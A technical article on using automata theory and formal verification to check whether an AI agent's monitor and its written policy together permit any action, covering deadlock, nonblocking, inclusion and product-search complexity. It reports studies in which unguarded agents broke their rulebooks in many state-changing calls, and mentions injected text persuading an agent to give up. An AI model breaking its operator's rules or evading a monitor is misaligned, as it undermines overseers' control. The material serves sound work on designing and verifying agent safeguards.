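# Checking by formal verification whether a monitor and an agent's policy can permit any action together

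## Monitors, agent policies and the automata that describe them

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and a set of tools, such as functions that read a customer's record or pay out money, and then runs the tool calls the model proposes. An operator can constrain the agent by giving the model written rules about what it may do and when, and by placing a monitor between the model and its tools. The monitor is separate software that checks every proposed call and blocks the ones that break its own rules. Two sets of rules that are each sensible alone can together leave the agent with no permitted action, or no way to finish its task. Formal verification, which proves facts about every possible run of a system instead of sampling a few, offers ways to detect such conflicts before deployment. These methods are based on automata theory, the study of simple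 abstract machines that move from state to state as they read a sequence of symbols.

### Actions, traces and monitors

An action is one step that the agent can propose, such as a tool call. It comes from a fixed set called the alphabet, written Σ in the literature. A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of actions; later on, traces also include events from the environment. The empty trace, ε, represents the state before anything has happened. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) includes infinite traces because many systems should never terminate. In that paper, a member of the alphabet may be an action, a system state or a pair of the two, as long as it has a finite description and an observer can see it.

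A monitor checks each proposed action before it takes effect and permits or blocks it. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), the monitor suspends the proposed tool call and computes the state the system would be in afterwards. If that state complies with the rules, the tool runs and the new state becomes the current one. Otherwise, the monitor keeps the old state and returns feedback to the agent, which can then try something else. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a policy engine at Google, described in *Sapien*, that splits this cycle into two functions. One tests a proposed call without changing the engine's state, and the other updates the state once the call has returned a result.

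The theory began with monitors that terminate a program when it is about to break a rule, which Schneider studied in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He also considered monitors that notify the program so that it can substitute another step, and concluded that allowing these alongside halting monitors does not change which policies can be enforced. Requiring monitors to notify instead of halt would make some policies unenforceable, because some rules permit a trace up to a certain point and then permit no continuation, so the program has no permitted step to substitute. Schneider left open whether such rules matter in practice. They may rarely matter when one careful person writes one monitor, but two people writing separate rules can produce them without noticing.

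The monitors discussed here only permit or block actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that insert and suppress actions.

### Three meanings of "policy"

People who work on agents use "policy" for at least three different things, and a proof about one does not apply to the others. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical paper on guardrails for tool-using agents, Ray (2026) uses the word in all three ways within a few pages.

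In security, a policy maps every finite trace *t* to the set π(*t*) of actions that the agent is permitted to take next. The set may contain several actions, one, or none.

In machine learning, "the policy" usually means the trained model, or the probabilities with which it chooses its next action given what it has seen so far. The chosen action is not guaranteed to lie in π(*t*), even when the model's instructions include the permissions. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often an unguarded agent broke the rules on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under a written rulebook. In the airline domain, 234 of the agent's 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) broke at least one of the clauses they had encoded for a program to check. In the retail domain the share was 30.8%. The airline figure falls to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation,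 but even at that rate the rulebook can't be treated as a description of what the agent does.

The remaining meaning of "policy", from control theory and game theory, is a strategy, which is a rule *f* that picks one action after each trace. A strategy that respects the permissions always has *f*(*t*) in π(*t*), but the permissions do not determine which strategy the agent follows. Tiffany and colleagues make this point about their own engine, whose policies regulate which calls the agent may make but not which permitted path it takes.

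From here on, "agent policy" means the agent's written permissions unless otherwise noted, and "behaviour" means what the agent does. If the monitor and the agent policy permit no action in common, no strategy can obey both, however capable the model is. The model may also never choose an action that both permit.

### Finite automata

A rule such as "no refund before identification" refers to the whole past of a conversation, and the past can grow without limit. A finite automaton reduces it to a fixed number of cases. It consists of

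- a finite set of states *Q*,
- a start state *q*₀ in *Q*,
- the alphabet Σ, and
- a transition table δ, which gives for each state and action at most one next state.

The automaton starts in *q*₀ and reads a trace one action at a time, using the table to find the next state. If the table has no entry for an action in the current state, the automaton does not permit that action there. The automaton's language is the set of traces it can read without reaching a missing entry. Textbook automata usually also mark some states as accepting and count only the traces that end in one of them. This marking is unnecessary for permissions, because a trace remains acceptable until it breaks a rule.

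A state thus summarizes everything in the past that affects what may happen next. Schneider's first example, a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, needs only two states. In the state "no file read" the program may do anything, and reading a file leads to the state "file read", where it may do anything except send. However long the program runs, the automaton records only whether it has read a file. Rule languages for agents use the same idea. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a monitor whose rules are programs in the proof language Lean, provides an operator called ONCE, which holds if a matching event occurred earlier. For an event of one fixed kind, a two-state automaton can check the same condition.

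Schneider named these machines security automata. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, by Alpern and Schneider, had already described the class without naming it. Schneider's definition is broader than the one above because it allows a countably infinite set of states and several start states, and δ may give a set of next states for a single action. The automaton then keeps a set *Q′* of states it might be in. When it reads action *a*, it replaces *Q′* with the union of δ(*q*, *a*) over all *q* in *Q′*. It rejects the trace when *Q′* becomes empty.

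The engine of Tiffany and colleagues shows why it is useful to allow an automaton several current states at once. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice and to answer a colleague's question, and both tasks begin with a search of the inbox. The first search could serve either task, so the engine keeps both possibilities open. Once the agent forwards a message, the engine drops any possibility under which that message is not the invoice. For finite automata, allowing several current states is only a convenience, since one can always build an equivalent machine with a single current state, though a machine with *n* states may need as many as 2ⁿ states in that form.

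### Safety properties and prefix-closed traces

Not every requirement fits into such a machine. The ones that do are safety properties, which informally demand that nothing bad ever happens. A set *P* of traces is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. In symbols, with σ[..*i*] for the first *i* steps of σ,

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every trace τ.

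The finite beginning σ[..*i*] is a bad prefix, so a violation always shows up after finitely many steps. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) gives a small example, the set that contains only the infinite all-zero and all-one sequences. Any other infinite sequence of zeros and ones has a 0 next to a 1 somewhere, and no continuation after that point can put the sequence in the set.

It follows that the permitted traces are prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of a permitted trace is also permitted. If some beginning *u* of a trace *t* is not in *P*, then *u* has a bad prefix *v*, and no trace that starts with *v* is in *P*. Since *t* also starts with *v*, *t* is not in *P* either. This argument requires the definition to cover finite traces. Basin and colleagues give the example of the set of all infinite traces that start with the action *a*. This set is a safety property if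 only infinite traces are considered, but not if finite traces are included, because the empty trace is outside the set but can be extended to a trace in it.

Schneider derived prefix closure from the practical limits on monitors. A monitor cannot see the future, and the program may stop at any moment. If a trace were unacceptable now and acceptable only after some further step, the monitor would have to forbid it now, since that step might never come. A monitor that rejects a trace must also do so after a finite time. Schneider concluded that monitors of his kind can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce all of them. For example, no monitor can enforce a safety property that the passage of time alone can violate, because it cannot stop time. Ray restates the result for agents. If a monitor must decide before each action commits, and has reliable answers to the questions in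 its rules about that action, it can enforce exactly those nonempty safety properties whose permitted finite traces it can recognise.

Requirements that something good must eventually happen fall outside the class. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. An automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has broken no rule at any finite point. Tiffany and colleagues concede the same limit for agents. If an attacker's text persuades the agent to give up, the agent makes no unauthorised call and the monitor does not intervene.

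This creates a problem for anyone who combines rules. Removing traces from a set that satisfies a safety property never produces a violation, so a stricter monitor passes every safety test that a laxer one passes. Schneider gives the extreme case of a policy that permits no executions, and warns that strengthening a policy can have serious drawbacks. Even the set {ε}, under which the agent may never take a first step, is a safety property. An agent that can do nothing will therefore pass any test that checks only for forbidden actions.

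### A refund that nobody can start

A small example shows how this comes about. A shop lets an agent handle refunds, with three actions in the alphabet. With *lookup* the agent identifies the customer by opening the customer's record. With *consent* it asks the customer's permission and records a yes. With *refund* it pays the money back. (A customer can of course refuse, and that makes the answer an event outside the agent's control, a complication that can wait.)

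The monitor is designed to protect privacy and money. It lets the agent open a record or move funds only after the customer has agreed, and each agreement covers one refund.

| Monitor's state | lookup | consent | refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| no consent (start) | blocked | → consent held | blocked |
| consent held | → consent held | → consent held | → no consent |

The agent policy is meant to guard against impostors, so the agent should know who a person is before asking them to agree to anything.

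| Agent policy's state | lookup | consent | refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| unidentified (start) | → identified | not permitted | not permitted |
| identified | → identified | → identified | → identified |

Both concerns are common. Sankar and colleagues tested their monitor with five language models on τ²-bench, and it blocked 1,702 calls. Of these, 338 were attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation, and another 411 came out of order, mostly because the agent acted before it had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. Like the confirmation in the table, theirs expire after one use, but they are stricter because each applies only to the exact call that the customer saw.

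A reviewer who tested either automaton alone would see it permit refunds under sensible conditions. The monitor permits *consent, refund* and *consent, refund, consent, refund*, but not *consent, refund, refund*, because the first refund uses up the consent. The agent policy permits *lookup, refund*, followed by any number of further refunds.

When both start together, the monitor is in "no consent" and permits only *consent*, while the agent policy is in "unidentified" and permits only *lookup*. No action appears in both sets, so the only trace that both permit is ε. Retrying does not help, because a blocked proposal does not change the monitor's state. Yu and colleagues encountered a similar problem in rules that a language model had extracted from a written policy.

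The tables show only which actions are permitted, so they can't tell us how a deployed model would behave. It might propose *lookup* repeatedly until it ran out of turns. It might instead break its own rules by asking for consent straight away, which the monitor would allow, and the lookup and refund could then follow. This is plausible, given how often the unguarded agent of Yu and colleagues broke its rulebook. The shop would then see refunds completing normally in its tests, and would discover the contradiction only when it switched to a model that follows instructions better.

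## What it means for two policies to permit an action together

The shop's two rule sets permit no first step together, as the first rows of the two tables show. Other pairs of rule sets permit a first step together, or even thousands of steps, but still never let the agent pay a refund. Whether two policies are compatible can therefore mean five different questions, and the answer for the same pair can change from one question to the next.

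### Five questions about the product

A joint state is a pair (*m*, *p*) of the monitor's current state *m* and the agent policy's current state *p*. M(*m*) is the set of actions the monitor permits in *m*, and A(*p*) is the set the agent policy permits in *p*. An action in both sets is jointly permitted. The product is the automaton whose states are the joint states and whose transitions are the jointly permitted actions. L(M) and L(A) are the sets of finite traces that the monitor and the agent policy permit, respectively. For now, only the agent acts, and nothing happens in the environment.

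Some of the questions also require defining a finished state, which is a joint state in which the task counts as complete. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, uses the standard convention that some states of each automaton are marked as complete, and a joint state is finished when both of its parts are marked. If the monitor has no rules about completion, one can mark all its states, so that a joint state is finished whenever the agent policy's part is marked. A run can continue after a finished state. Verdier and Raclet (2014), in *Quotient of Acceptance Specifications under Reachability Constraints*, use marks for checkpoints and rollbacks as well as the end of a session. For an agent that serves one customer after another, "ready for the next customer" is a natural choice of finished state.

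The five questions are then as follows.

1. Next action: in the current joint state (*m*, *p*), is there an action in both M(*m*) and A(*p*)?
2. Reachability: does some trace in both L(M) and L(A) end with a given action, such as *refund*, or lead to a finished state?
3. Deadlock freedom: does every reachable, unfinished joint state have at least one jointly permitted action?
4. Nonblocking: from every reachable joint state, can the agent still get to some finished state?
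5. Inclusion: is L(A) a subset of L(M), so that the monitor never has to block an agent that keeps to its policy?

### Small examples that tell them apart

Any two of the questions have different answers in at least one of four variations on the refund desk. In all four, the task is complete once the agent has paid the refund.

In the first, the monitor has a single state, in which it permits only *lookup*. The agent policy permits *lookup* any number of times and *refund* at any time. The agent can look up records forever, so it always has a permitted action but never finishes.

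In the second case, the monitor and the agent policy both permit the agent to pay at once or to open the customer's record first. Paying at once completes the task. If the agent opens the record, the monitor next permits only *consent* and the agent policy permits only *refund*, so they have no permitted action in common and the agent cannot continue.

The third case has a strict monitor that permits *refund* at the start and nothing else. The agent policy permits both *refund* and *lookup*. The monitor therefore blocks *lookup*, but the refund always goes through.

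In the fourth, the monitor permits everything, but the agent policy permits one *lookup* and then nothing, perhaps because its author forgot a rule.

| Example | Next action at the start | *refund* reachable | Deadlock-free | Nonblocking | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refund desk | no | no | no | no | no |
| Endless lookup | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Dead end | yes | yes | no | no | no |
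| Strict monitor | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Forgotten rule | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Any two columns differ in at least one row, so no two of the questions are equivalent, but some answers imply others. A nonblocking product is deadlock-free, because an unfinished state with no way out cannot lead to a finished one. It also has a reachable finished state, because the start is itself a reachable joint state and so must lead to one. Inclusion implies none of the other four. It does guarantee that the jointly permitted actions are always exactly those the agent policy permits, so any dead end in the product comes from the agent policy alone, as in the last row.

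Tightening the rules also affects the answers to these questions differently. Removing permissions can make fewer actions reachable, but never more. It can either create or destroy deadlock freedom and nonblocking. In the dead-end example, a new rule that forbids *lookup* at the start removes the bad branch and repairs the product. Inclusion becomes easier to satisfy when the agent policy is tightened and harder when the monitor is. Adding rules may therefore resolve a conflict, but the operator has to run the check again afterwards.

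### Looking things up for ever

A test for deadlock passes the endless-lookup example. Ware and Malik (2011), in *A State-Based Characterisation of the Conflict Preorder*, say that two processes are in conflict if together they can reach a state from which termination is no longer possible. The cause can be deadlock, where neither can do anything, or livelock, where the system keeps running but never terminates. Verdier and Raclet define livelock as a loop that contains no marked (finished) state and has no transition leading out of it. In a finite automaton these are the only two ways to fail, because an agent that can no longer reach a finished state eventually either gets stuck or enters a region that it can never leave and that contains no finished state.

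If the product is nonblocking, the agent can always finish, but it may never do so. Ware and Malik point out that an automaton with an infinite loop can be nonblocking, provided a way out of the loop always remains. Suppose the monitor of the first example also permitted *refund*. The agent could still look up records indefinitely, and the product would be nonblocking because the refund would stay available throughout.

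Nonblocking is also a stronger condition than reachability. Ware and Malik contrast it with "may" testing, which only checks whether termination is possible from the initial state. The dead-end example passes that test. Trial runs would not reveal the problem if the agent happened to pay at once in every one.

This makes nonblocking impossible to express in linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for requirements. An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all of its runs do. In the nonblocking product just described, both *lookup* and *refund* are always available, while in the original product only *lookup* is. The original product's one endless run is also a run of the nonblocking product, so the original satisfies every LTL formula that the nonblocking product satisfies, even though it is blocking. So no LTL formula can distinguish the two by holding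 only for the nonblocking one. Verdier and Raclet state that the property needs a branching-time logic such as CTL, where it is written AG(EF(*final*)), meaning that at every point of every run, some continuation reaches a final state.

### The first step settles "any action at all"

One might expect to need a search to find out whether two policies ever permit any action together. While only the agent moves, no search is necessary. To get to any joint state other than the start, the agent must first take a jointly permitted action at the start. If there is such an action, the answer is yes. If there is none, the start is the only reachable joint state and the answer is no. One comparison of two sets, M(*q*₀) and A(*q*₀) with each automaton's own start state, decides it. (An outside event could move the pair out of a stuck start, which is one reason why the environment needs separate treatment.)

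The other questions depend on which joint states the agent can reach. In the original refund example, the joint state "consent held, identified" permits all three actions, *lookup*, *consent* and *refund*. A reviewer who saw only that pair of rows would find nothing wrong, but the agent can never reach that state. A reviewer could also wrongly object to two rows with no action in common, which do no harm if the two automata are never in those states at the same time.

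### Tests that always pass

Two modelling choices can turn a compatibility test into one that no pair of policies could fail.

The first involves the empty trace. A standard question about automata is whether their languages have anything in common. Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, take it as their starting point before turning to automata with prefix-closed languages, for which they ask instead about equality with another language. For sets of permissions the original question is useless. L(M) and L(A) are prefix-closed, so each contains ε, and so does their intersection. In the original refund example the intersection is {ε}, which is not empty, and the test reports that all is well. Even rules that nobody could follow get through. The contract language of Fenech, Pace and Schneider, in *Automatic Conflict Detection on Contracts*,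 includes an impossible contract, written ⊥, and the empty trace has not yet broken even that one. (This is Gerardo Schneider, not the Schneider of security automata.)

The remedy is to require more than the empty trace ε. Requiring at least one action gives the next-action question at the start, and requiring a trace that ends in a finished state gives reachability. The reachability version works only if the states marked as finished really are finished. *Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)* (Massacci and Siahaan, 2009) represents Schneider's security automata as machines in which every state is accepting except an error state that the machine can't leave. This works well for recognising violations. But if someone treats "accepting" as "finished" and leaves out the error state, every joint state counts as finished. Any product is then deadlock-free and nonblocking by definition, even if nobody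 can start a refund in it.

The other choice is an action that is always available. If the alphabet contains *wait*, which changes nothing and which both sides permit in every state, then every joint state has a jointly permitted action. The answer to the next-action question is then yes, and deadlock freedom holds, regardless of the remaining rules. Adding *wait* to the original refund desk removes the deadlock from the report, but the customer still gets no money. An action such as "send the customer a message" has the same effect if both sides always permit it.

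A *wait* step that returns to the same state can't make *refund* reachable or the product nonblocking, because it brings the agent no closer to finishing. But if the agent may hand any case to a human at any time, and the designer marks the handover as finished, the product is always nonblocking. The shop may intend this, but it is still worth running the check again with the handover unmarked, to learn whether the agent can ever complete a refund itself.

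### Nonconflicting languages

Supervisory control, the branch of control theory that studies how to restrict systems like these, has a compact condition for two sets of rules to fit together. Let *K*ᴹ be the set of complete traces on the monitor's side, those that end in a state the monitor marks as complete, and let *K*ᴬ be the same for the agent policy. Write pre(*K*) for the set of all beginnings of traces in *K*. The two languages are nonconflicting if

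pre(*K*ᴹ ∩ *K*ᴬ) = pre(*K*ᴹ) ∩ pre(*K*ᴬ).

The left side of the condition contains the partial traces that can be extended to a completion both policies accept. The right side contains the partial traces that each policy can complete separately, possibly in different ways. Everything on the left is also on the right, so the condition rules out only partial traces that each policy can complete but that have no completion both accept.

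Suppose a customer returns two items. The agent policy counts the case as complete after two refunds, but the monitor allows only one refund per case and then counts the case as closed. Then *K*ᴹ contains only the trace *refund*, and *K*ᴬ contains only *refund, refund*. They share no trace, so the left side is empty, while the right side contains ε and *refund*. The agent refunds one item and then gets stuck, although neither set of rules is faulty on its own. Masopust gives an equally small abstract example of two nonblocking automata over a single action *a* whose combination blocks after *a*.

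If each automaton is nonblocking by itself, the equation holds exactly when their product is nonblocking. Every trace an automaton permits can then be extended to a complete trace of that automaton, so L(M) = pre(*K*ᴹ) and L(A) = pre(*K*ᴬ). The right side of the equation is therefore the set of all traces the two permit together, and the left side is the set of those that can still end in a finished state.

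Without that assumption the equation can miss a problem. Suppose both rule sets permit the agent to delete the customer's record, but neither permits any way to finish afterwards. A trace containing the deletion is in neither pre(*K*ᴹ) nor pre(*K*ᴬ), so it can't make the equation fail, even though the product contains a dead end. Ware and Malik avoid this by defining two automata as "nonconflicting" if their combination is nonblocking. They also warn that checking the parts separately reveals little about the combination. Two processes that are each free of conflict alone may conflict together, and a process that has a conflict alone may lose it in combination, for instance when a monitor blocks the only step that leads to a dead end in the agent's policy.

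Prefix-closed languages always satisfy the equation, since taking prefixes changes neither side. L(M) and L(A) are prefix-closed, so putting them into the formula in place of *K*ᴹ and *K*ᴬ gives another test that always passes.

### Inclusion and security-by-contract

Inclusion has its own tradition, which grew out of the problem of running downloaded programs on phones and smart cards. In *Matching in security-by-contract for mobile code*, Bielova, Dragoni and colleagues propose that a digital signature should do more than certify where a program came from. It should also bind the program to a contract that describes its security behaviour. As Massacci and Siahaan explain the scheme, the contract is an upper bound on what the program does, and the device's policy describes what programs may do there. The two match if every trace the contract allows is one the policy also allows. (The vocabulary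 can confuse, because their "policy" has the monitor's role here and their "contract" is on the program's side.)

One example concerns a phone's address book and calendar. A program's contract forbids it to make any network connections after opening this data. The phone's policy allows a program to make only secure connections after opening it. The contract is stricter, so inclusion holds. If the two rules were swapped, inclusion would fail, and the witness would be a program that opens the address book and then makes a secure connection.

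A stricter way to match, called simulation, compares the two automata step by step instead of trace by trace. It accepts fewer programs, but for deterministic policies, such as the tables used here, the two methods give the same answer.

The phone first checks the evidence that the code complies with its contract, which may be a trusted signature or a proof. If the contract then matches the policy, the phone can run the program without a monitor, which saves processor time and battery. If the match fails, the phone can still run the program under a monitor. Failure of inclusion means that the program needs monitoring, which is much less serious than a deadlock.

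Proving that L(A) ⊆ L(M) does not justify dropping the monitor for a language-model agent. The argument for dropping it assumes that the contract is a true upper bound on behaviour, and Yu and colleagues' measurements of unguarded agents show that a written agent policy is not such a bound. If the inclusion holds, the monitor will never obstruct the agent while it follows its rules, but the monitor is still needed for when the agent breaks them.

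### Requirements that run into a wall later

Engineers sometimes overlook a version of this problem when they write timing requirements. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *rt-Inconsistency*, call a set of requirements rt-inconsistent if some finite stretch of events satisfies all of them but no infinite continuation does, and rt-consistent otherwise. Plain consistency is weaker, because it requires only that some system can satisfy them all.

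Their example has two rules for infrared lamps in a system with a diagnostic request. Once the request is set, the first rule forbids the lamps from staying off for more than 10 seconds, and the second forbids them from being on in the next 6 seconds. Both are easy to satisfy if nobody makes the request. But if the request arrives at second 4 and stays on until second 10, the first rule requires the lamps to be on right after second 14, while the second, which counts from the end of the request, keeps them off until second 16. Neither rule is broken up to second 14, but every possible continuation after that breaks at least one.

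For a finite product without clocks or finished states, rt-consistency is equivalent to deadlock freedom, because every trace can be continued forever exactly when every reachable joint state has a next action. Adding clocks helps with the *wait* trap. A deadline forbids waiting beyond a certain moment, so *wait* is no longer permitted in every state, and a deadlock that an untimed *wait* would have hidden can be detected.

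Post and colleagues checked six sets of requirements from automotive projects at Bosch that had already been thoroughly reviewed. All six were consistent, but three contained an error that showed up as rt-inconsistency. The responsible engineers acknowledged and repaired all three errors, one of which required a major revision. Six sets from one company are a small sample, but the result suggests that careful readers miss conflicts of this kind and that checking only whether the rules are satisfiable won't find them.

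One can remove the conflict between the lamp rules by dropping or weakening the second rule, or by adding two more that limit the request to 3 seconds and then keep it off for at least 10, so that the dangerous sequence never begins. Post and colleagues caution that rt-inconsistent requirements do not imply a deadlock in every system that satisfies them, since a particular system may never produce the sequence that leads to one. This caution applies to every check on rules. For example, an agent that always pays at once never reaches the dead end.

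### When one side requires what the other forbids

So far, both policies have only permitted or withheld actions. Real rulebooks also impose duties, which can make two policies conflict even when they permit many of the same actions. Suppose the agent's policy requires it to freeze an account as soon as a customer reports a stolen card, but the monitor reserves freezing for human staff and blocks it. Both policies permit *lookup* in this situation, so comparing permissions reveals an overlap, but an agent that performs the lookup still fails in its duty to freeze the account immediately.

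Fenech and colleagues built a method for finding such conflicts in contracts. Their language has operators for obligation, O(*a*), permission, P(*a*), and prohibition, F(*a*), and it lets the author say that two actions contradict each other. They recognise four kinds of conflict:

- an obligation and a prohibition of the same action,
- a permission and a prohibition of the same action,
- obligations of two contradictory actions, and
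- a permission of one action with an obligation of another that contradicts it.

The method translates the contract into an automaton, labels each state with the obligations, permissions and prohibitions in force there, and searches for a reachable state with a clash. The labels are necessary because traces don't record unused permissions and no trace can violate a permission, so a clash between P(*a*) and F(*a*) can't be detected from the set of acceptable traces.

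A clash between permission and prohibition, where the agent policy permits an action and the monitor blocks it, occurs in some reachable joint state exactly when inclusion fails. Calling this a conflict would mean treating many useful monitors as faulty, including the strict one in the table, which never prevents a refund. A clash between obligation and prohibition is more serious because the agent breaks a rule whatever it does next.

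Their main example shows how such a clash can go unnoticed. One clause obliges a party to do *b* after *a*, and another forbids *b* after *b*. Doing *a* and *b* one after the other, in either order, causes no conflict. But if the party does both at the same time, *b* is then both obligatory and forbidden. Models that issue several tool calls in parallel would require the same care.

In a case study, Fenech and colleagues analysed a draft contract of ten clauses between an airline and the company that runs its check-in desks. One clause obliged the crew, from the moment the desk opened, to issue a boarding card to any passenger with correct details. Another forbade them to issue any boarding card once the desk had closed. The tool reported the conflict, along with a trace in which the desk closes just as a passenger's details are checked. The repair limited the duty to the time before closing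 and declared the two events mutually exclusive. Fenech and colleagues considered automatic repair impractical because most of the formally possible changes would make no sense at a real desk. Detection is easier to automate. In *A Framework for Conflict Analysis of Normative Texts*, Angelov, Camilleri and Schneider later added a translator to the same tool so that users could write their rules in a restricted form of English.

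The airline contract also imposes a fine for each breach. Conflicting duties therefore need not cause a deadlock, because a crew that cannot satisfy both clauses can pay the fine and carry on.

How to catch these conflicts between a monitor and an agent's policy depends on when the duty falls due. If the agent must freeze the account in its next step, the modeller can make *freeze* the only action in A(*p*). If the monitor blocks *freeze*, the overlap is then empty, and the search for deadlocks finds it. A duty with no deadline, like the paid seller's duty to deliver, doesn't fit into a set of permissions. If freezing the account has no deadline, the modeller can instead treat every state as unfinished until the agent has done it. The nonblocking check then fails if the monitor always blocks *freeze*, no matter how many lookups the two sides allow.

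## The product construction and the reachability check

Four of the five questions depend on which joint states are reachable. A program can find these states by searching the product from its start state. The search also produces traces that show how each problem arises.

### The construction and the search

Take a monitor M with states *Q*ᴹ, start state *m*₀ and transition table δᴹ, and an agent policy A with states *Q*ᴬ, start state *p*₀ and table δᴬ. Both are deterministic, meaning that each state has at most one transition per action, and both use the alphabet Σ. Their product has

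- all pairs in *Q*ᴹ × *Q*ᴬ as its states,
- the pair (*m*₀, *p*₀) as its start, and
- the transition δ((*m*, *p*), *a*) = (δᴹ(*m*, *a*), δᴬ(*p*, *a*)) if both tables have an entry for *a*, and no transition on *a* otherwise.

The product can read one more action exactly when both automata can, so its language is L(M) ∩ L(A). The construction dates to Rabin and Scott (1959). Chistikov and Rino (2026) call it a cornerstone of automata theory in *Intersecting Dense Automata*.

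If the monitor has no rule about an action in the shared alphabet, the modeller must add transitions that permit the action and leave the monitor's state unchanged. Otherwise the missing transitions count as a block, and the search reports conflicts that do not exist.

The search then runs as follows.

1. Put the start in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. Take the joint state (*m*, *p*) at the front of the queue and compute M(*m*) ∩ A(*p*).
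3. If this set is empty and (*m*, *p*) is unfinished, report a deadlock.
4. For each action *a* in the set, look up the next joint state. If it is new, mark it as seen, record (*m*, *p*) and *a* as the way the search got there, and add it to the back of the queue.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty. The seen states are then exactly the reachable ones.
6. Label every seen state that is finished. Working backwards, label each seen state that has a transition to a labelled one, and continue until no new labels appear.
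7. Report any seen state without a label. From there the agent can no longer finish, so the product is blocking.

The records from step 4 lead from any seen state back to the start, and reversing them gives a trace to that state. No shorter trace exists because the queue makes the search breadth-first, so it processes every state one action away from the start before any state two actions away. The search is guaranteed to end because there are finitely many joint states, but rules about amounts or recipients can remove that guarantee.

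### The refund desk again

The product of the shop's two automata has four joint states.

| Monitor, agent policy | Monitor permits | Agent policy permits | Jointly permitted | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no consent, unidentified (start) | consent | lookup | none | yes |
| no consent, identified | consent | all three | consent | no |
| consent held, unidentified | all three | lookup | lookup | no |
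| consent held, identified | all three | all three | all three | no |

The search removes the start state from the queue, finds no shared action and reports a deadlock after the empty trace. The queue is now empty, so the search ends, having reached only one of the four joint states. The agent could go on to pay a refund if it were in any of the other three, but it can never reach them.

If the monitor instead permits *lookup* without consent and stays in "no consent" when the agent uses it, *lookup* leads from the start to "no consent, identified". From there, *consent* leads to "consent held, identified", and *refund* leads back. Three of the four joint states are now reachable, and none of them is a deadlock. The shortest trace with a refund is *lookup, consent, refund*.

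The shop could instead change the agent policy so that the agent may ask for consent before it knows who the customer is. A refund would again take three steps, this time *consent, lookup, refund*, and all four joint states would be reachable. The search doesn't show which repair is better. The first lets the agent open records without the customer's agreement and the second makes impersonation easier, so the shop has to decide which is more acceptable.

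The backward search starts from finished states, but the two automata don't record enough to identify them. The agent is in "no consent, identified" both right after the lookup and right after the refund, so if the modeller marks that joint state as finished, the case counts as complete before the agent has paid anything. Adding a third automaton solves this. It permits every action and records only whether the agent has paid a refund. The product then has eight joint states, five of which are reachable with the repaired monitor. The agent has paid in two of those five. The backward search starts from these two and also labels the other three, so the repaired desk is nonblocking.

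### What the search costs

For one monitor and one agent policy, the search expands each joint state once and considers at most |Σ| actions there, so the number of steps is at most proportional to |*Q*ᴹ| · |*Q*ᴬ| · |Σ|. The backward pass adds about the same number of steps. A monitor with 200 states and a policy with 500 have 100,000 joint states, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily.

Nondeterministic automata can require more computation, because a state may have many transitions for the same action. The usual product pairs every transition of one automaton with every transition of the other that has the same label. With *n* states on each side, this can produce on the order of *n*⁴ transitions. Chistikov and Rino found that about *n*³ are enough when the alphabet is fixed. In their construction, the first automaton moves and records which action it read, and then the second moves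 on the same action. This doesn't help with rule tables like the shop's, since a deterministic product has at most |Σ| · *n*² transitions.

The number of monitors matters much more than their size. Operators may run several, such as one for privacy and one for spending, and the agent can act only if all of them permit the action. Checking their rule sets two at a time can miss a deadlock. Suppose that at the start one set permits *lookup* and *consent*, another *consent* and *refund*, and a third *refund* and *lookup*. Any two sets share an action, but no action is permitted by all three.

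The check therefore has to search the product of all the automata, which can have *n*ᵏ joint states for *k* automata with *n* states each. Twelve monitors with five states each, combined with an agent policy of 50 states, have about 12 billion joint states. For any fixed *k*, the search time is still polynomial in *n*. But when the number of automata is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as Kozen showed in 1977. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Every known algorithm for such problems needs exponential time in the worst case.

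*Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025) explains both halves of this result. The check needs little memory because a program that guesses a path through the product only has to store its current joint state and a step counter. The problem is hard because many small automata can together check a long computation. They read a trace that lists the computation step by step, including each symbol the machine reads or writes. One automaton checks the trace against the machine's program, and others each track a single memory cell and reject the trace if it gives the wrong contents for that cell. The automata can all accept the same trace only if the machine accepts its input.

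The construction applies almost directly to monitors. For a machine with *n* memory cells, each automaton has only about log *n* states. All but one of the automata only permit or reject, as a monitor does. The remaining one follows the program and distinguishes finished from unfinished states. So it can be very hard to find out whether an agent can ever finish, even with a single agent policy and a collection of tiny monitors.

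### Can a better algorithm avoid the product?

*On the intersection of finite automata* (Lipton, 2009) points out that for some pairs of automata, the smallest automaton for the intersection has about as many states as the two sizes multiplied. But checking only whether the intersection is empty need not involve building an automaton for it. Lipton and his co-authors tried hard to find a faster test and failed, so they asked what would follow if one existed.

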